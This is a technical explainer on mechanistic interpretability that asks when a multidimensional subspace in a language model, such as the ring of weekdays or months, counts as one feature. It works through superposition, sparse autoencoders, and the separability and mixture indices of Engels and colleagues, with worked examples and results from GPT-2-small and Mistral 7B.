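# When a multidimensional subspace in a neural network counts as a single feature

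## What does it mean for a network to represent one thing in several dimensions?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Most work in the field breaks the network's internal state into features, each of which represents something about the input, such as the text being in French or a word being plural. Researchers have usually treated a feature as a single direction in the space of internal states, so that the state moves further in that direction as the feature gets stronger. But language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as rings, each of which lies in a plane rather than along a line. That plane might hold one two-dimensional feature, or several simpler features that happen to share it. Researchers have proposed several tests to distinguish these cases, but the tests sometimes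 give different results.

### Activation vectors, features and directions

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In GPT-2-small, the list has 768 entries, so each activation vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, researchers look for meaning in combinations of entries.

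Definitions of "feature" vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for any geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. A less demanding definition is more useful for counting dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a *d*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns *d* numbers to each input in some subset of inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. Its example is the function that maps number tokens to their values, which has one dimension and is active only on numbers.

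The simplest way to store such a feature is to multiply its one number by a fixed direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the well-known word arithmetic in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives "queen". Two directions are enough to reproduce it. If the first coordinate stands for royalty and the second for gender, we can place queen at (1, 1), king at (1, −1), woman at (0, 1) and man at (0, −1). Then (1, −1) − (0, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

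A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to represent far more things than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit in the extra features through superposition, which means giving features directions that are only nearly at right angles. In one of their toy models, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when all five were often active, but when each was rarely active it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

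The pentagon example shows why rarity matters. Its five directions are 72 degrees apart, and we can measure each feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every projection and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, each gets a projection of 0.19, while the inactive second feature gets 0.62. Superposition is useful only if such interference is uncommon. It also remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, partly because neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network that has room to keep them apart.

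Researchers usually find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model trained to rebuild activation vectors as weighted sums of a few directions, called dictionary elements, from a large learned set. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the coefficients. The second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. For the word "queens", an SAE might use 2.1 times a royalty direction, 1.4 times a female direction and 0.9 times a plural direction (the numbers are invented), and leave thousands of other elements unused.

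### Seven points on a ring

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of SAEs for GPT-2-small and for Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and found groups of elements that together trace out circles. In one such plane the activation vectors for the weekdays lie in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Real rings are lopsided and noisy. An idealised one is easier to reason about:

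| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The features in this table can be counted in three ways. There could be seven, each with its own direction, so that on the token "Tuesday" the Tuesday feature has the value 1 and the others 0. There could be two, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, each with values between −1 and 1. Or there could be a single two-dimensional feature, a function that assigns the pair (0.62, 0.78) to "Tuesday". All three descriptions reconstruct the activation vectors exactly, so checking them against the vectors one by one can't determine which to prefer. The pentagon is ambiguous in the same way, because five unrelated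 features in superposition occupy the same points as one cyclic feature with five values, as long as no two of the five are ever active together.

SAEs cannot settle how many features the days of the week form, because their training favours the answer "seven". Reconstructing Tuesday from a horizontal and a vertical element takes two active elements with coefficients that sum to 1.40, while a single element pointing straight at Tuesday needs a coefficient of only 1. Engels and colleagues make a similar argument that an SAE with enough elements will cover a two-dimensional feature with many directions. Because each SAE element is a single direction, the SAE will split a ring into separate directions however the network uses it.

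*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the many-feature description is true of some networks and the coordinate description is true of others. The paper distinguishes presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which carry a quantity such as a coordinate or a cosine. One of its networks compressed records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input, so the months were twelve features, but the network still arranged them in a ring because January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than with August. Another network learned to add numbers modulo 113 from data in which no two numbers occurred together more often than chance would predict. It also formed rings, but it was computing with sines and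 cosines. Keeping only the directions for those values left accuracy at 94 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 3 per cent. A ring is therefore weak evidence about whether the features that form it code presence or value.

### Two ways to count dimensions

The "dimension" of a feature can mean two things. Its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the feature's shape. A circle has span dimension two, because it fits in a plane but not on a line, and intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate any point on it. For a filled disc, both are two. A helix has span dimension three and intrinsic dimension one.

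Curved shapes of low intrinsic dimension are called feature manifolds, and they also occur outside calendar concepts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that the running count of characters lies on curved, low-dimensional manifolds, which families of SAE-like features divide into overlapping ranges. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* extends the search to quantities such as bracket depth and indentation in three smaller models. One-dimensional manifolds emerged where the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. Where it had to combine information from several positions, the shapes had more dimensions or no coherent form.

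When people call the weekday ring "multidimensional", they mean that it spans more than one dimension. It can span more dimensions than a flat plot suggests. In the word-compression network of Prieto and colleagues, for example, the ring of months also ripples up and down in a third direction. Strictly speaking, the seven isolated weekday points have an intrinsic dimension of zero. Saying they have an intrinsic dimension of one assumes that positions between the days could also mean something.

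### Two senses of "linear"

Much of the early argument about rings was an argument about a word. Elhage and colleagues had called a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space", and the claim that networks work this way became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of that paper's authors, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), after an early version of the work by Engels and colleagues had made its ambiguity plain. The definition, he wrote, had run together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and this has two parts:

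- **Composition as addition.** When two features are present, the activation vector contains the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

A ring inside a plane violates the first claim but can satisfy the second. No single direction holds the weekdays: Tuesday and Sunday both sit at 0.62 along the horizontal axis, and no other axis preserves the cyclic order. But the plane can be one term in a sum. If a sentence mentions Tuesday and is in French, the activation vector can contain Tuesday's point in the weekday plane plus a French direction outside it. Scaling also works if a longer vector at 51 degrees means that Tuesday is more strongly present. Each day then has its own ray from the origin, and changing the day changes the angle. Olah's condition for addition is that the plane be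 nearly at right angles to other features, which he notes is sufficient but not strictly necessary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a simple example in which a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction overlap. Both features can still be read off exactly, by measuring "cat" along a line perpendicular to "happy" and "happy" along a line perpendicular to "cat".

Olah considered the second claim much deeper. He wrote that most interpretability methods could adapt with little change if features turned out to have several dimensions, whereas a failure of addition and scaling would force researchers to start over. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a geometric reason to separate the claims. Any invertible linear map of the activation space takes lines to lines and planes to planes, so linearity alone does not favour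 one dimension over two. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) keep the older usage in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, listing the weekday and month circles as counterexamples to the "strong" hypothesis that every feature is a linear direction. They differ from Olah only over what to call the circles. Engels and colleagues describe their rings as linear in that a flat subspace contains them, and non-linear in that the subspace is not a line.

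Real rings may not satisfy the scaling condition. Prieto and colleagues point out that a cosine does not scale. Doubling a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, for example, gives 1.24, which is not the cosine of any angle. If later layers treat distance from the origin as strength, a doubled Tuesday vector represents Tuesday more strongly. If they work only with points on a circle of fixed size, the doubled vector is an invalid input. Only experiments on a particular network can show which is true of it.

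### Why the count matters

A standard form of explanation is the circuit, a diagram whose nodes are components or features of the network and whose arrows show how information flows between them. The choice of features therefore determines what an explanation can refer to. Suppose a model correctly completes "Two days from Monday is". If the weekday is one two-dimensional feature, the explanation is short, because the model only has to rotate the weekday vector by 103 degrees. If each day is a separate feature, the explanation is a table of 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and a number of days to add. If each of the two coordinates is a separate feature, the explanation is a pair of trigonometric formulas, and neither coordinate can be explained separately because each output coordinate depends on both input coordinates.

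Interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation vector during a run to see how the output changes, depend just as much on how features are counted. If a researcher who wants to replace Tuesday with Saturday treats the horizontal coordinate as a separate feature and swaps only that, the result is (−0.22, 0.78). This vector lies at 106 degrees, almost exactly in the direction of Wednesday. If the researcher instead treats Tuesday as a separate feature and deletes its direction from every activation vector, Tuesday vanishes, but the whole ring is also flattened onto a line. What is left of Monday then points closer to Sunday's original direction than to Monday's. Even a successful intervention would not be conclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several structures that represent the concept.

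### Independence in bits

Statistics offers a way to ask whether two coordinates belong together. Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Mutual information measures how far they depart from this, as the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If two fair coins are tossed independently, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. The ratio of these two quantities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0 bits. If the coins always match, heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence. The ratio is then 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit, because the result of one coin determines the other.

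The weekday coordinates resemble the glued coins more than the separate ones. If the seven days are equally likely, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation but are far from independent. The vertical coordinate differs for every day, so it completely determines the horizontal one, and the two share 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day. Engels and colleagues based half of their test for a genuine two-dimensional feature on this shared information, reasoning that coordinates which share none are really two features.

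## How do the separability and mixture tests work?

The test checks for shared information and for alternatives that never occur together, such as two breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues used both checks to define a reducible feature, one that breaks up into simpler features, and called every other feature irreducible. They then turned each check into a numerical score, because the activation vectors of a real network may not satisfy either condition exactly.

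### The definition

Suppose a feature *f* assigns *d* numbers to each input on which it is active. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space, and *p* is the probability distribution of these points when such inputs are drawn at random. The distribution excludes inputs on which *f* is inactive. Including them would put most of the distribution for a rare feature like the weekday at a single point, because most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays.

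Before splitting the feature, an analyst may turn the axes and move the origin:

(a, b) = R f + c

Here R is an orthonormal matrix, which rotates or reflects the points without stretching them, and c is a fixed vector that shifts them. The first *k* of the new coordinates make up a, and the remaining *d* − *k* make up b. In a plane, a and b are single numbers, so splitting the feature just means choosing two perpendicular axes. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c satisfies at least one of two conditions:

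- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In the separability condition, p(a) is the distribution of a when we ignore b, and likewise for p(b). The equation is the definition of independence. The shift c does not affect independence, because moving all the points together does not change what we can infer about one coordinate from the other.

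In the mixture condition, w is the share of points that the Dirac delta function, δ, places at b = 0. In a plane, these points lie exactly on a line. The rest follow p₂, which can spread over the plane but must not overlap with the part on the line. The shift matters in this condition because the line need not pass through the origin. Engels and colleagues write *p* for every distribution in the formula, and the subscripts are added here. If *p* were the same distribution on both sides, the equation would force all of the points onto the line.

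### What the conditions exclude

On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues describe a separable feature as the sum of two statistically independent features, and a mixture as the sum of two features that never co-occur.

Separability excludes quantities that merely turn up together. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. Every place has both, so the two numbers are always active at the same time, and a plot of them fills a plane. But if knowing the latitude tells us nothing about the longitude, there is little reason to treat the pair as one thing. (The example is idealised, since the places people write about cluster in certain parts of the world.)

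The mixture condition excludes sets of alternatives. For example, a network might represent dog breeds with one direction per breed, so that a poodle activates one direction and a beagle activates another. Together, the directions span a space with many dimensions, but no dog activates more than one of them. The condition also requires one part to have lower dimension. Without this requirement, every feature would count as a mixture, because any feature can be split into its values on half of the inputs and its values on the other half, and those two pieces never occur together.

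In an appendix, Engels and colleagues say they wanted a representation that "fundamentally takes multiple dimensions". Its points should be spread through the space, since a concentration in one region would probably belong to a lower-dimensional feature. A circle can pass even though it does not fill the plane, because the definition only excludes concentrations on flat pieces of the space, such as lines, and no line contains more than two points of a circle.

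### Two indices

The exact conditions give a yes or a no. To allow for degrees, Engels and colleagues replaced each of them with an index. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between the two groups of coordinates and the minimum runs over all the rotations R. If some rotation makes the groups independent, S is zero. A high S means that the groups share information however we turn the axes.

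The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all vectors v in the feature's space and all numbers c. In a plane, the points with v · f + c = 0 form a line, and |v · f + c| grows in proportion to a point's distance from it. The square root is the root-mean-square of that quantity over all the points, a kind of average distance. P is therefore the share of points that lie within a small fraction ε of the average distance from the line, and Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. Without the average on the right-hand side, we could make the left-hand side as small as we liked by shrinking v and c, and every point would count as close.

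*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives an example. Suppose a two-dimensional feature lies mostly along one axis on 60 per cent of its tokens and mostly along the other on the rest. If v points along the second axis, v · f is close to zero for the 60 per cent, so the index is about 0.60.

A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible only if S is high and M is low. The mixture index is looser than the condition it replaces because it measures how many points lie in a band but not whether they are separated from the rest. A distribution that is merely dense in the middle therefore also scores above zero.

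### Three cases worked by hand

**A triangle.** Suppose a network represents three equally common breeds with a one-hot code, which has one coordinate per breed, equal to 1 for the breed that is present and 0 for the others. The three points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) lie in a plane, where they form an equilateral triangle. With the centre at the origin and the corners at distance 1, we can place them like this:

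| Breed | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Beagle | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Collie | −0.50 | −0.87 |

The beagle and the collie lie on the same vertical line. Let a be the vertical coordinate and b the horizontal coordinate plus 0.5. Then b is 0 for the beagle and the collie and 1.5 for the poodle, so the mixture condition holds with w = 2/3. The coordinates a and b are also never both non-zero.

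The index leads to the same conclusion. The distances from the line are 0, 0 and 1.5, with a root-mean-square of 0.87, so the band with ε = 0.1 extends 0.087 to either side. It contains two of the three points, and no band that narrow can contain all three, so M is 2/3, or 0.67.

The separability index alone would not detect this. The horizontal coordinate has two values, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so its uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The vertical coordinate differs for each breed, so it determines the horizontal one, and the two share 0.92 bits of information. At most other rotations, both coordinates identify the breed and share the full 1.58 bits. S is therefore 0.92, far from zero, even though the triangle is just three alternatives.

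**A Gaussian cloud.** A Gaussian cloud is a scatter of points with a bell-shaped density. Suppose its standard deviation is 2 along one diagonal of the plane and 1 along the other. On the ordinary horizontal and vertical axes, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which here comes to 0.32 bits. But if we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that they run along the diagonals, the density is proportional to

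exp(−a²/8 − b²/2) = exp(−a²/8) × exp(−b²/2)

This density is a function of a times a function of b, so the coordinates are independent and S is 0. Engels and colleagues note that a rotation can do the same for every Gaussian, because some rotation always removes the correlations and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. The weekday coordinates are dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

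A Gaussian projected onto any axis is a bell curve, with 8 per cent of its points within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean. Moving this band away from the mean widens it a little, because the points' average distance from the band's centre grows, but the density falls faster, so the band contains fewer points. M is therefore 0.08, so the cloud is separable but not a mixture.

**A heptagon.** On the ideal ring of equally likely weekdays, the vertical coordinate identifies the day, but the horizontal coordinate does so only for Monday, because the other six days share their values in pairs. On six days out of seven, then, someone who knows only the horizontal coordinate is still one bit short of knowing the day. That accounts for the 1.95 bits that the coordinates share:

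log₂ 7 − 6/7 = 2.81 − 0.86 = 1.95 bits

No rotation brings the shared information below 1.95 bits, so S is 1.95. Two days have the same coordinate on an axis only if the line between them is perpendicular to that axis. The lines between corners of a regular heptagon run in seven directions, 25.7 degrees apart, and no two of those directions are at right angles. At any rotation, then, days can share a coordinate on only one of the two axes, and at most three pairs do. When no pair does, each coordinate alone identifies the day and the shared information is 2.81 bits.

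The mixture index M is at least 2/7, because a line can pass through any two of the seven days. The three days closest to lying on a line are neighbours, such as Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. Sunday and Tuesday are at 0.62 on the horizontal axis and Monday is at 1.00, so a band would have to extend 0.19 to either side of its centre line to hold all three. With ε = 0.1, the band extends only about 0.11, so M stays at 2/7, or 0.29.

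The exact definition makes this heptagon reducible. Monday and Tuesday lie on a line that contains none of the other five days, which satisfies the mixture condition with w = 2/7. With a little noise, each day becomes a small smear and no line holds a positive share of the points, so the heptagon no longer meets the condition. Noise has the same effect on the triangle. The exact condition therefore gives the same result for both shapes, with or without noise, and only the size of the index distinguishes them, at 0.67 for the triangle and 0.29 for the heptagon.

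### Estimating the indices from data

Real features come as clouds of sampled points, so Engels and colleagues wrote procedures for estimating both indices in two dimensions. For separability, the steps are:

1. Subtract the mean from every point, divide by the root-mean-square length and multiply by √2, so that the average variance along an axis is 1.
2. Rotate the points to one of 1,000 angles.
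3. Clip the data to a 6 by 6 square around the origin and divide the square into a 40 by 40 grid, whose cells are 0.15 wide.
4. Treat the share of points in each cell as p(a, b), add up rows and columns to get p(a) and p(b), and compute the mutual information.
5. Repeat for every angle and keep the smallest value.

The estimated mutual information depends on the grid and the number of points. On a perfectly smooth circle, one exact coordinate determines the other except for its sign, so the true mutual information is infinite. A grid with 40 bins per axis limits the estimate to log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. Independent coordinates have zero mutual information, but with a few thousand points in 1,600 cells, some cells end up fuller than others by chance, and the estimate stays above zero. Scores are therefore comparable only between features measured with the same grid and similar numbers of points.

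The mixture index needs a search over lines. Counting the points in a band gives a search algorithm little to work with, because a small movement of the line usually leaves the count unchanged. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smooth one:

σ( (ε − |v · f + c| / √E[(v · f + c)²]) / T )

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a point well inside the band contributes nearly 1, a point well outside nearly 0, and a point near the edge something in between. The temperature T controls how blurred the edge is. The procedure adjusts v and c over 10,000 steps of gradient descent, using all the points at each step, while T falls steadily from 1 to 0. It then counts the points inside the final band without the sigmoid.

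Gradient descent can settle on a band that is not the densest one, which makes the reported mixture index too low. Similarly, a search over a finite set of angles can miss the best rotation, which makes the separability index too high. Both errors make a feature look more irreducible than it is, although coarse grid cells can offset the second by hiding some of the shared information.

Specifying a rotation takes one angle in two dimensions, three in three dimensions and ten in five, so checking every combination on a fine grid soon becomes impractical. For the larger clusters in language models, Engels and colleagues instead averaged the scores over several two-dimensional projections.

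### Four synthetic distributions

Engels and colleagues tried the procedures on four synthetic features, labelled a to d. The table lists the features' scores alongside the cases worked by hand.

| Points | Separability index (bits) | ε-mixture index | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.92 | 0.67 | Mixture |
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 | Separable |
| Heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 | Irreducible, going by the indices |
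| Feature a | 0.37 | 0.64 | Likely a mixture |
| Feature b | 2.68 | 0.18 | Irreducible |
| Feature c | 0.12 | 0.08 | Likely separable |
| Feature d | 0.25 | 0.26 | Disputed (see below) |

Features a, b and c behave as the definition suggests. Almost 64 per cent of feature a lies in one narrow band. Feature b has no such band, and its components share a lot of information at every rotation. Feature c scores about the same as a Gaussian cloud would. Its mixture index is 0.0794, compared with a theoretical 0.0797 for a Gaussian, and sampling could account for the 0.12 bits of apparent shared information.

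Engels and colleagues contradict themselves about feature d. They label it "irreducible" under its plots, but in the caption for the whole figure they call it likely a mixture and likely separable, either of which would make it reducible. An earlier version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), has the same mismatch. The label is probably the mistake, because they based the caption on the scores, and feature d shares less than a tenth as much information as feature b.

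The caption has less support for calling feature d a mixture. Feature d's share of 0.26 is lower than the heptagon's 0.29, so the same standard would also make a perfect ring of weekdays a likely mixture, along with the actual weekday ring in GPT-2-small, which scores 0.475. Feature d's low separability index is a better reason to call it reducible.

Engels and colleagues give no rule for deciding from the two scores whether a subspace counts as a single feature, and their cut-off for a small separability score varies. In the caption about features c and d, they treat anything under 0.5 bits as small and so likely separable, but in the caption about feature a, they call 0.37 bits a medium value. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that the indices return a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. They also considered a definition based on how a network performs a task,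 but set it aside because it needs a specific set of prompts and so cannot guide an open-ended search.

### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues used the definition to revise the superposition hypothesis. They write the original, for an input t with activation vector x, as

x(t) = Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ(t)

where the vᵢ are the nearly perpendicular directions of the one-dimensional features fᵢ. The revised version is

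x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t)

where each fᵢ(t) is now a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix that places the list in its own subspace.

The revised hypothesis requires every fᵢ to be low-dimensional and irreducible. Otherwise, it would allow arbitrary groupings, such as counting the weekday plane and a direction for French text as one three-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call their version stricter than the original because any multidimensional feature can also be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones. A network that fits the revised hypothesis therefore also fits the original, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

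Engels and colleagues also extend "nearly perpendicular" from directions to subspaces. They call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value. They then prove that a space can hold a great many subspaces that are δ-orthogonal to one another. It was already known that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. The proof divides these directions into groups of at most *m*, where *m* is the largest dimension a feature may have, and takes the subspace that each group spans.

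Bundling costs some precision. If the original directions have dot products of at most δ, the subspaces are only guaranteed to be orthogonal to within

δm / (1 − δm)

With δ = 0.01 and planes (*m* = 2), this is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, so the possible interference roughly doubles. To reduce it again, we have to start with directions that are closer to perpendicular, and there are fewer of those. The guaranteed number of subspaces is still exponential in the dimension of the activation space, but the exponent shrinks as 1/*m*².

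Engels and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which is exponentially larger than the guaranteed number, so the true capacity could be anywhere between the two. If it is close to the guaranteed number, extra dimensions greatly reduce the number of features that fit, and training would strongly favour representing each feature in as few dimensions as possible. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension. A network with mostly one-dimensional features and a few rings would lose much less capacity.

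Engels and colleagues changed one part of the hypothesis between versions. In the earlier version, they required any set of features to be statistically independent on the inputs where all of them are active. If the month and the weather were correlated in a network's training text, its representations of them could not count as separate features, even if they occupied perpendicular subspaces. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 omits this requirement from the formal statement, although the sentence introducing the hypothesis still describes it as positing independence between features. Under the formal statement, the month and the weather can be correlated and still count as two features, provided that each is irreducible.

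## What have the tests found in language models?

The separability and mixture indices score a subspace that a researcher has already chosen, so finding candidates in a space of 768 or more dimensions requires another method. Engels and colleagues used an SAE to propose candidates in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. They found rings for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, but little else that they could interpret. Researchers have since searched newer models, mostly with tools built on the assumption that features have several dimensions, without testing whether they do.

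### From dictionary elements to candidate planes

The search has four steps:

1. Sort the SAE's dictionary elements into clusters that point in similar directions.
2. Run the SAE on many activation vectors and rebuild each vector using only the elements in one cluster. Skip any vector for which no element in the cluster is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the vectors vary along them.
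4. Plot the vectors on pairs of components, then look for shapes such as rings or compute the two indices.

The second step removes everything else in the activation vector. For example, if a French sentence mentions Tuesday, rebuilding its vector from the weekday cluster leaves out the direction for French.

Engels and colleagues argue that an irreducible two-dimensional feature should appear as a single cluster of SAE elements. Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE with enough elements will spread many of them around the plane, and neighbouring elements will point in similar directions. The argument assumes that the feature is not a mixture. If it were, a single element might be enough to represent a large share of its points, and adding more would improve the SAE less.

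The simplest way to form clusters is to link any two elements whose cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is above a threshold, and put all elements connected by a chain of links in the same cluster. On the idealised ring, with one element per day, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 therefore puts all seven days in one cluster, even though Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90.

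The same threshold would split a flat ring of five evenly spaced elements, because neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.31. But the rings in GPT-2 are shaped more like cones, because their points also vary along a shared direction that tracks intensity. If each of the five elements had a shared component as long as its component in the plane, the similarity between neighbours would rise to 0.65 and the ring would stay in one cluster. Whether the search finds a ring can therefore depend on details unrelated to reducibility.

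The method worked on synthetic data. Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and drew each point from one circle or the other. An SAE with 64 elements learned directions that each lay almost exactly in one of the two planes, and clustering correctly grouped the directions by plane. This was an easy case, since no point combined the two circles and the researchers told the algorithm to find two clusters.

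### Three rings in GPT-2-small

Engels and colleagues used an existing SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2-small, with about 25,000 elements. They sorted these elements into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which puts similar items together in a chosen number of groups. They looked at plots of about 500 clusters and picked out the three rings. The circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first was the intensity direction.

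They also scored all 1,000 clusters. For each one, they computed the separability index S and the mixture index M on up to four planes, which paired the first component with the second, the second with the third, and so on up to the fifth. They averaged each index over the planes and ranked the clusters by

S × (1 − M)

A footnote gives an alternative ranking, in which the clusters are sorted separately by each index and each cluster's score is the smaller of its positions in the two lists.

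| Ring | Rank by product | Rank by position |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years of the twentieth century | 15 | 12 |

The weekdays and years barely move in the ranking, but the months drop from 28th to 105th. With the product, a high score on one index can make up for a poor score on the other, while the alternative uses only one of the two positions. Neither formula follows from the definition of irreducibility, and Engels and colleagues describe theirs as one of many possible choices.

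The product may also depend much more on the separability index, S, than on the mixture index, M. Across the four synthetic features from the previous section, S varied by a factor of more than 20 and 1 − M by a factor of less than 3. If real clusters vary in a similar way, separability mostly determines their ranking by product.

Averaging the separability index over planes can also hide a multidimensional feature. If a cluster contains a flat ring and some independent noise, the ring's plane has a high index, but the planes that contain only noise have an index near zero, so the average is low. The procedure also never pairs, say, the second and fourth components, so it can miss a dependence between them.

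### How much the rankings show

If the scores were unrelated to the rings, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 of 1,000 clusters would be about 1 in 50,000, and in the top 105 under the alternative ranking, about 1 in 900. So the indices do respond to something the rings have in common. Engels and colleagues wrote on their conference poster, "Our manually identified clusters score highly!"

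But the researchers had chosen those clusters because they looked like rings, and the indices favour rings by design, as the heptagon's scores show. The result is good evidence that the indices can recognise a ring in noisy data from a real model. It is much weaker evidence that the weekday plane holds one feature, because the visual selection and the indices both depended on the same shape.

Starting from the high scores and checking whether they lead to multidimensional features would be more informative. The top 28 clusters include the three rings and 25 others, eight of which rank above the weekdays. Engels and colleagues plotted the highest-ranked clusters and coloured the points by the current token and by the next one. Colouring by the current token showed clear patterns in all of them. In two clusters, which they label "such" and "B", the points also grouped to some extent by the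 next token. They suggest that these two might be belief states, which are a model's estimates of the hidden state of the process that generates its input. Other researchers had found belief states in small transformers trained on artificial data.

Most of the high-ranked clusters have no such interpretation, so they could be features that nobody has understood or false positives. Rarely active clusters are likely to produce some false positives, because small samples inflate the separability index.

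A threshold would help only if there were a reason to set it at a particular value. Some cluster will always rank first, even in a network with no multidimensional features. Scores for clusters from a randomly initialised network would provide a baseline, but would not show which of the trained network's clusters were single features.

Engels and colleagues call their evidence for the multidimensional superposition hypothesis preliminary, but later papers sometimes omit this caveat. For example, *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), which looks for directions that control writing style, cites their work for the unqualified claim that some features are "irreducibly multi-dimensional".

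### The search in Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Mistral 7B, each with 65,536 elements. Spectral clustering was hard to run on that many, so for layer 8 they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 elements each.

They inspected roughly 2,000 of these by eye and found the weekday and month rings again, but no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. Finding the same two rings in a different model, with a different clustering method, makes it unlikely that they are an accident of one SAE. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference to the weekday cluster, which broke down only when the threshold was so low that everything merged or so high that everything separated. This check started from a cluster they already knew about,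 so it provides no evidence about features the search missed.

The Mistral rings also contain "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January. This could mean that the model uses positions around the ring to represent time. But word statistics alone could also put "winter" there, as they arranged the months in a ring in Prieto and colleagues' word-compression network.

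The whole search produced five rings from about 2,500 inspected clusters. Engels and colleagues offer four possible explanations for finding so few:

- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, which makes them hard to recognise in flat plots.
- The clustering may not be powerful enough to find some features.
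- There may not be many to find.

### Grouping elements by when they are active

Work on a newer model gives some support to the explanation that the clustering misses features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped elements by when they were active, because elements that cover different parts of a shape need not point in similar directions. They used an Ising model, which gives each pair of elements a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and close to zero if they are related only through other elements.

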